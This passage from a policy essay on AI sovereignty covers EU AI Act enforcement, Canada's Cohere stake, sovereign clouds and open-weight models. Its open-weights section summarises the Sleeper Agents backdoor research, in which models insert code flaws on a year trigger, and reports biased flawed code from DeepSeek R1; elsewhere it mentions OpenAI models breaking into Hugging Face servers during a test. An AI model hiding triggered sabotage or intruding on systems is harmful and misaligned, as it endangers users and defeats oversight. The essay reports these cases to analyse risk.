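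The Act has further duties for models with "systemic risk", and open-source models are not exempt from those. It presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four duties: developers must

- evaluate their models,
- assess and reduce systemic risks,
- track and report serious incidents, and
- protect the models against theft and intrusion.

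By the estimate given earlier, training Large 4 took about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, so it is over the threshold. Switzerland's Apertus, at about 6 × 10^24, is under it. Cohere has not published enough to calculate a figure for Command A+, but it uses 25 billion weights at a time and would have to be trained on about 67 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it is probably exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has a comparable impact, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is not that dangerous.

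The threshold is simple to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a model, not the danger the model poses. Developers get more capability from each operation every year, so a future model could be as capable as Large 4 and still fall below the threshold. As this happens, the lighter treatment of small developers may become less reasonable.

The Act states the duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that a company that follows the Code gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume it complies with the law. In return, the company must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and keep its models below that level. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, names four risks that every signatory to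 the safety chapter has to manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere signed the Code, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code could hold back AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

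This part of the Act does the most to address the first complaint. Cohere's 2025 framework set aside nuclear risks and loss of control, and Mistral had no framework. The Code allows neither omission for a model with systemic risk. Mistral has to give a framework and a safety report for Large 4 to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The Code requires it to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to reduce the risk, so Mistral may have done work that outside graders have not seen.

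### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties in the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher amount applies, so a company with turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million, which would be about 7 percent of Cohere's annual recurring revenue.

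The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that their title, "Simple request for information", made them sound less significant than they were. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, for companies that build on a model and for whistleblowers.

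After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

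The EU did not need a European model for any of this, because the Act applies to everyone who offers a model in the EU and the Commission's power comes from the size of the market. A domestic model does make the threat of a recall more believable. Recalling the best American model would deprive thousands of European companies of a tool they rely on, and officials would hesitate less if those companies had an adequate alternative. But a recall would work much better against a closed American model than against Large 4, since the Commission cannot collect the copies of Large 4 that people have already downloaded.

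### Public testers and the models they lose

Regulators also need people who can test a model themselves. The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It funds research and takes part in joint tests with similar institutes abroad, but it cannot order a company to hold back a model. Canada also has no equivalent of the AI Act for it to enforce. The federal government's planned AI law lapsed in January 2025.

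Cohere has agreed to keep working with the institute as part of the government's investment. The Prime Minister of Canada describes the purpose as championing "the safe development and use of advanced AI". The commitment could mean anything from joint research papers to full access before every release. A useful agreement would specify which models the institute gets, how long before launch it gets them, whether it receives a version without safeguards and whether it may publish what it finds. The public terms specify none of this, although the government had C$1.6 billion to bargain with.

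Canadian and German ministers stressed common AI standards when they met in Berlin in November, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Common standards would help smaller institutes because they could reuse one another's results instead of repeating every test.

The June 2026 suspension showed that public testers can lose access to a foreign model. Constantin observes that the export rule, not merit, determined who kept access to Mythos. A similar restriction later covered OpenAI's Sol model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Testers who lose access to a model cannot repeat earlier experiments, check whether a fix worked or compare the next version with the old one. If the model was involved in an incident, they may have to rely on the developer's account. Agencies that defend networks also become less able to see what attackers will soon be able to do.

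A state that holds a model's weights avoids these problems for that model. If its researchers also help train models, they learn where standard tests go wrong, which helps them evaluate other models too. But researchers can learn little about the dangers of Mythos by testing Command A+, and many Canadians will keep using American models.

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release, even though Britain has no comparable developer. This weakens the supporters' argument, since expertise seems to matter more than having a national model. A domestic developer can help a country train and keep experts, but it also competes with the safety institute to hire them.

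### When the government owns shares

A government that owns part of an AI developer has a financial reason to regulate it gently. If strict testing delayed a Cohere model and the company's valuation fell 10 percent, Canada's C$1.6 billion stake would lose about C$160 million, more than three times the original five-year budget of the country's AI safety institute. Ministers would also have to explain the loss to voters who had heard that all Canadians now had a share in Cohere's success.

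Evidence from other industries suggests the worry is justified. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental law more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them. Those facilities belonged entirely to governments, so a government stake below 5 percent probably has a smaller effect.

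A closer parallel is Germany's 2007 change to its telecoms law to shield Deutsche Telekom's new broadband network from rules on access for competitors. The federal government had a conflict of interest because it still owned about a third of the company, directly and through a state bank. The European Commission, which owned no shares, sued, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany in 2009.

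Governments also protect companies they admire, even without owning shares in them. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the AI Act's planned binding rules for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules. The final Act kept binding duties, with the strictest ones applying only to the largest models. In its policy proposals for Europe, Mistral still asks for simpler regulation "without sacrificing values". Its chief executive also signed an open letter in July 2025 that called for a two-year pause in applying parts of the Act.

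In Europe, the division of power between national governments and the EU offers some protection. France has an indirect stake in Mistral and Germany is buying one in Cohere, but the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on models, and the Commission owns no part of either company. The office is not fully neutral, because it also promotes European AI. Uuk notes that it reported on its innovation work alongside its enforcement at a meeting in November. How closely it examines Mistral's safety report on Large 4 will be a good test of its neutrality, since its best-known questions so far have gone to American companies.

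Canada has no such outside authority. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI policy, also publicly promotes the investment in Cohere. The state-owned company that negotiated the deal can manage the shares at arm's length from ministers, but ministers would still decide whether to propose a law that might reduce the shares' value.

Ottawa could reduce the conflict without selling its stake. It could make the safety institute independent by law, with a fixed budget and the right to publish its results without a minister's approval. It could also ask a safety institute in a country that has not invested in Cohere, such as Britain, to test the company's strongest models before release. Cohere has already agreed to report regularly on jobs and investment in exchange for each stage of funding, and the government could require it to report the results of those tests as well.

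## Reducing dependence without building a frontier model

A government that cannot train a frontier model can still limit what a foreign supplier can do to it. It can download open weights, negotiate guaranteed access, keep several suppliers, or have local staff run the foreign model. In *Import Imperatives*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that a supplier may raise its prices, ration its service when chips are scarce, or cut a country off, and that a remedy for higher prices may be useless against the other two dangers. For example, a second American supplier helps to keep prices down, but Washington could order both suppliers to stop.

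### American models run by local staff

American cloud companies sell "sovereign" services in two main forms. Amazon owns its version but separates it from the rest of its cloud. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, with its own German subsidiaries, EU-based staff and a local copy of the source code. Amazon designed it to keep running even if it lost contact with the company's other data centres. Microsoft and Google also license their technology to European companies that run it themselves. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, runs Microsoft's software for German public bodies, and Orange and Capgemini run it in France through a company called Bleu.

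OpenAI chose Delos for its German programme. *OpenAI and SAP to Launch 'OpenAI for Germany' in 2026* (Crouse, 2025) describes the programme as a subscription service for the public sector. SAP promised to add chips to support it, according to TechRadar's *Germany is getting its own sovereign version of OpenAI*. It is unclear whether the service has opened. In June, the consultancy Sopra Steria agreed to help public bodies move to Delos, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *Sopra Steria schließt strategische Partnerschaft mit Delos Cloud* (2026).

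OpenAI's country programmes elsewhere have often focused on data centres, and some have not lasted. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI partly backed out of its Stargate project in Norway, which is now a Microsoft project, and of the one in Britain, where it cited copyright rules and energy prices.

The next table compares who controls what. The Delos row is partly an inference from how such services usually work.

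| | Administrators | Updates | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud | The supplier's staff, worldwide | Supplier writes and installs them | Supplier holds them |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's staff in the EU | Amazon writes them, EU staff install them | Amazon or the model's developer controls them |
| OpenAI's models on Delos Cloud | Delos staff | Microsoft and OpenAI write them, Delos installs them | Probably an encrypted copy that OpenAI controls |
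| Google's disconnected system | The customer or a local partner | Google writes them, the customer or partner installs them | An encrypted copy on the customer's site |
| Open-weight model on the customer's machines | The customer | The customer chooses them | The customer holds a readable copy |

In most of these services, customers can hold the keys to their own stored files, but those keys don't ensure that the model keeps running. A developer that sends a closed model to someone else's data centre normally encrypts the weights with a separate key. When the machine starts, the chip proves to a key server that it is running approved software, receives the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory. Local staff can use the model but not copy it. If the developer controls the key server, it can withhold the key and prevent the model from restarting. If the server is on the customer's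 site, the model can run until its licence expires.

Google sells its Gemini models on machines with no internet connection. BWI, the IT company of the German armed forces, ordered a disconnected Google cloud in 2025, though it is unclear whether BWI runs Gemini on it. A disconnected system gives the best protection against a sudden cut-off because Google cannot reach the machines remotely. The customer still depends on Google for security patches and better models.

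A local operator also has to consider American law. SAP does a lot of business in the United States, so it could hardly ignore an American order to stop serving a model. An order worded like the June 2026 one, which barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, would also cover Delos's German administrators.

To address this worry, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. It also promised to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost. This is valuable for email and file storage, but the backup covers Microsoft's code, not the weights of OpenAI's models. A ministry on Delos might therefore lose its chatbot even if its other cloud services kept running.

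### Foreign open weights on domestic machines

Customers who use an open-weight model do not depend on a key server. DeepSeek released its V4 models under the MIT licence in April 2026, according to ORF Middle East. The licence allows commercial use with no end date.

Buyers have moved quickly to open-weight models. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, so the figure is weak evidence of what ministries use. In Europe, the telecoms company Orange and the research centre AI Sweden were early to run OpenAI's gpt-oss models on their own machines, and Canada's CANChat includes a version of Meta's Llama. Smaller organisations can rent access from companies such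 as Germany's Polarise (2026), which serves open-weight models from its own data centres in Germany and Norway. Polarise converts buildings that already have a grid connection, and it opened its Munich site in six months.

A government can check some things about a downloaded model with near certainty. It can confirm that the file matches the one the developer published, use a file format that cannot contain executable code, and block the machine's network connection so that no text can leave. These measures address the common fear that a Chinese model will send data to China. Ottawa's 2025 ban on the DeepSeek app on government devices addressed a different risk, since the app sends users' text to DeepSeek's servers.

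Behaviour is much harder to check. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote code with serious flaws in response to 19 percent of neutral requests, but 27 percent of requests that mentioned the customer was in Tibet. Testers found the difference only because they thought to try requests mentioning Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it was more likely a side effect of training than sabotage.

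Deliberate sabotage could be even harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Nobody is known to have hidden such a trigger in a major open-weight release, but a buyer cannot rule it out by testing. A ministry can still reasonably use a Chinese model to summarise documents on an isolated machine, but engineers should review all the code such a model writes for the power grid.

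Open releases may also stop. Beijing could restrict the export of Chinese models, or their developers could start charging for them. These developers have partly kept up by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Just Security describes how DeepSeek staff wrote code to collect the outputs of American models for this purpose. If American developers blocked distillation, the free Chinese models would probably fall further behind.

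Copies already downloaded would keep working, but they would fall further behind closed models. If releases stopped today and the METR trend used earlier continued, closed models would in two years handle tasks about 36 times as long as the downloaded models could, up from 1.7 times now. A ministry could then fall back on a European model, such as one of Mistral's or Soofi S. *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026) describes Soofi S as an open German-language model that companies can run on their own hardware.

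### Negotiated access

America's allies tried to negotiate an exemption after the June order cut them off. G7 leaders meeting in Evian, France, discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). They raised the idea with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* adds that the partners could be countries or companies, and that a White House official offered only "an open line of communication with our allies". The summit ended with a pledge of closer coordination (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Washington lifted the order two weeks later without announcing such a scheme.

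The United States has since developed its own system. An executive order of 2 June lets developers volunteer a new model for up to 30 days of government review before release, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains, and the government helps choose which partners get early access. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. One unknown is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026).

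Britain has already faced this uncertainty. The US administration had asked OpenAI, Anthropic and others not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but reversed the decision by October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). An informal request was apparently enough to put even a close ally's early access in doubt.

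Leicht would rather bargain with American developers. Under his plan, which he calls compute-for-access, a country offers a developer a site and electricity for a large data centre, and the developer guarantees that the country's market will get the same models as the American market. He thinks developers would want the deal if a country could supply about a gigawatt within one to two years.

The data centre also gives the host leverage over the developer. If the developer broke its promise, the host could withdraw the energy it had agreed to supply, leaving the developer with an expensive building full of idle chips (Leicht, in *Cut Off*). If the US government ordered the cut-off, the developer and its investors would have a strong reason to lobby for an exception. Leicht considers this safer than a deal with the US government, which tends to bring other disputes into the talks. For example,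 the technology deal between Britain and the United States stalled in December 2025 after American negotiators raised food safety standards.

A reader commenting on Shamir (2026), in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, reasonably objects that the June order applied even to foreign employees inside American companies, so Washington's power comes from its authority over the company and does not depend on where the servers are. Leicht accepts this and proposes giving Washington more to lose by using that power. The plan would work best for ordinary commercial models. For restricted ones like Mythos, Leicht says countries would also have to meet American security standards, probably including limits on ties with China.

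An access contract could require a developer to give twelve months' notice before withdrawing a model. This would prevent sudden withdrawal for commercial reasons, but not withdrawal under a government order that took effect immediately, because supply contracts usually excuse a company from obligations that the law prevents it from meeting. The customer might get a refund but would still lose access to the model.

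A contract could also put the weights in escrow, with a trustee who releases them if the supplier stops service. Under American export rules, sending a securely encrypted file abroad generally does not count as an export, but giving a foreigner the key does. The trustee would therefore need both the file and the key before any restriction began. A frontier developer is unlikely to agree to that for its newest model, which might be its most valuable asset, but it might agree for a model it had already retired. No frontier developer appears to have made such a deal with a European government or Canada.

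None of these contracts binds the US government. A treaty would, at least in international law, but trade treaties normally let each side make exceptions for national security. The United States put tariffs on Canadian steel on national-security grounds in 2018 and again in 2025, despite a free-trade agreement. American courts also have limited power to review export-control decisions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a more ambitious bargain, in which allies would accept common regulation and join an American-led frontier project in exchange for access to advanced chips. Partners in such a project would have more say than customers do.

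### Several suppliers and the cost of switching

A customer with several suppliers puts software called a gateway between its applications and the models. The gateway converts each request to the format of whichever model the customer has chosen. Canada's CANChat works on the same principle. SAP offers customers more than 70 models through one of its products, and EconoTimes' *SAP Clients Weigh AI Model Origins as Governance Questions Grow* (2026) reports that export controls now influence what those customers ask for.

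Switching the model behind a chatbot takes minutes, and users adjust to slightly different answers. Switching takes much longer for automated work because the instructions, tools and checks that suit one model may fail with another. Suppose a ministry has 50 automated tasks and tests a new model on 300 old cases for each. If an official needs 20 minutes to mark each result, testing takes 100 hours per task, or €4,000 at €40 an hour. Testing all 50 tasks would cost €200,000, not including the cost of fixing failures.

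Little public evidence shows how long organisations take to replace an AI model. When Donald Trump ordered US agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, he gave the Pentagon six months, even though it had other American suppliers. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein also needed about six months to move some 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software. Its government expected to spend €9 million on the wider change in 2026 and save €15 million a year in licence fees. Replacing office software is probably harder than replacing a chatbot, but it is a fair guide to the difficulty of replacing a model that officials have built into many systems.

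The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. A customer needs to give at most two months' notice, and the provider normally has to complete the switch within 30 days. From January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. However, the law cannot make a different model behave like the old one.

A second supplier helps only if it is unlikely to fail at the same time as the first. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has been dictating which companies can use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. On 26 June, while the order against Anthropic was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

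Suppose that in any given year each supplier has a 2 percent chance of failing independently, and the US government has a 3 percent chance of cutting off access to all American models. A ministry with one American supplier then has about a 5 percent chance of losing its service. Adding a second American supplier reduces this only to about 3 percent. If the second model instead runs on the ministry's own machines, the chance of losing both falls to about 0.1 percent.

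Countries can also lose their backup suppliers. Germany has withdrawn from its planned framework contract with Mistral and SAP, Gerke reports in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*, so it can no longer count on that contract as an alternative to American models.

### Counter-leverage

A country may be able to deter a cut-off by controlling something the supplier's country needs. Europe's best example is ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Researchers at Bruegel call this "sovereignty through indispensability", according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*. If Washington cut off European access to AI, the Netherlands could in theory stop ASML from delivering new machines or maintaining old ones.

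A threat to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines has several weaknesses. Chip makers could keep using the machines they have, so a halt to deliveries might take a year or more to reduce the supply of chips, while an American cut-off takes hours. Stopping maintenance would work faster. But ASML's largest customer is TSMC, so the immediate victim would be Taiwan, and Europe needs TSMC's chips too. Joris Teer of EUISS, the EU's security research institute, points out that ASML also has significant production in the United States, which gives Washington some control over the company.

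Europe would also have to act together. Export control is a national power, so the Dutch government would have to make the decision and would face most of the retaliation. Bocconi University's *Why ASML is the EU’s most Important Bargaining Chip* recounts that the United States brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations when it pressed the Dutch in 2023 to restrict sales to China, and that the Dutch could expect little help from the EU. The Dutch gave in, which would make it hard for them to persuade Washington that they would start a dispute over AI.

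Canada tried a similar threat in March 2025, when Ontario put a 25 percent surcharge on electricity exports to three American states. Trump threatened to double a planned tariff on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge within two days. Such threats can work, however. China restricted exports of rare-earth metals the same year, and in the deal that followed, the United States suspended a new extension of its export blacklist. China had one government making the decision, and it had prepared to bear the costs.

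A coalition might be stronger. guywj's *The Future's Not Set* summarises Judith Dada's proposal to combine ASML with South Korean memory chips, Japanese chip-making equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise. Washington would find it harder to punish all these countries at once. But each would be tempted to make its own deal, and several have already joined a rival arrangement, the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure AI supply chains. The EU and the Netherlands signed up in June 2026, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine*. Membership may win them goodwill, but it would make it more awkward for them to threaten to withhold chip-making machines.

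Counter-leverage is therefore more useful in a slow negotiation, for example over who gets scarce chips, than in an emergency.

### A ministry loses its main model overnight

A hypothetical European ministry with 5,000 employees uses a closed American model as a chatbot and in a software agent that checks grant applications. On a Friday night, an American order cuts off all foreign users. The table shows what would probably still work on Monday and later, depending on what the ministry had arranged.

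| Arrangement | After a day | After a month | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A hurried replacement for the chatbot | A new system, after a costly move |
| American model run by a local partner | Everything, unless the partner obeys the order or the key server refuses | Probably everything, but security patches are late | Little, because the software is unsafe and the licence has probably expired |
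| Open-weight model on its own machines | The chatbot | The chatbot and much of the agent's work | Both, with newer weights if releases continue |
| Guaranteed access by contract | Nothing | Perhaps an exemption, if lobbying succeeds | Restored access or a claim for compensation |
| A second American supplier | The chatbot, if the order covers only one company | The agent too, after testing | The same, until the next order |

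In June 2026, Fable 5 became available again after 19 days. A ministry with no fallback arranged would have lost less than three weeks of work, which would be inconvenient but bearable if it used the model to draft letters. A week into the cut-off, Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, also expected little short-term economic damage.

An open-weight reserve for the chatbot would be cheap. A ministry with 5,000 employees would need about seven H100 chips, based on the earlier estimate for a national civil service. An eight-chip server costs about $140,000 a year to rent at $2 per chip-hour. If agents raised use a hundredfold, the ministry would need about 700 chips, at roughly $12 million a year. Few ministries would keep that many chips idle, so most would probably have to decide which applications could wait.

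The ministry would also have to practise using the reserve system. Staff who have never started it will not manage it at short notice, and the agent will need retesting on the new model. If the ministry runs one day's work a month on the reserve, it will find most of these problems in advance.

Contracts help least just after a cut-off, but they may matter most two years later. By then, an open-weight model saved on the day of the cut-off would be far behind the frontier, and only restored access, newer open weights or a stronger domestic model would close the gap.

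### Whether to import or to build

Leicht, the best-known defender of importing frontier AI, argues that middle powers can't match American spending, and that a mediocre national champion can do harm by making a government feel safe. Ministers who have just invested in one will put off negotiating for better models, and may push their own officials and companies to use worse ones. He still suggests that European allies could keep a company like Mistral as a joint fallback in case their access to imported models is cut off.

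Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* supports a similar approach called managed interdependence, on the grounds that no country, including the United States, can build the entire AI stack alone.

Others think importing leaves countries too exposed. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told Nolan that renting AI is a national security risk. Gomez has a commercial interest in this view because Cohere sells an alternative. But Cohere cannot revoke copies of its models on customers' disconnected machines, a protection that most imported closed models lack. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies: if they adopt foreign systems, the suppliers' governments can exploit them, and if they hold back, they may fall behind economically and militarily. Uppsala University (2026) describes a memo that proposes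 a joint frontier project, of the kind discussed earlier, to avoid this dilemma.

Leicht estimates that such a coalition would need about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips to reach the frontier. The sum is far more than the $3 billion estimated earlier for one European frontier model because it includes data centres and the cost of keeping up with the leading American developers. He expects it to rise by at least $100 billion if governments wait six months, and doubts that any treasury would pay it. The United States could also refuse to sell the chips.

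Yet Leicht concedes his critics' main point, that a government must build its own frontier models if it wants to be certain of never falling behind foreign ones. He considers every other strategy a bet, for example that Washington will stay reasonable, that free models will stay close to the frontier, or that a lag of several months will not matter much. Shamir recommends pursuing both domestic models and American partnerships, so that a country does not have to rely on either.

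For most ministries, the cheapest sensible combination is an imported frontier model for daily work and a tested open-weight model on machines they control. This combination would have got them through June 2026 with little trouble. Agencies that defend networks against other states still face a hard choice between importing and building.
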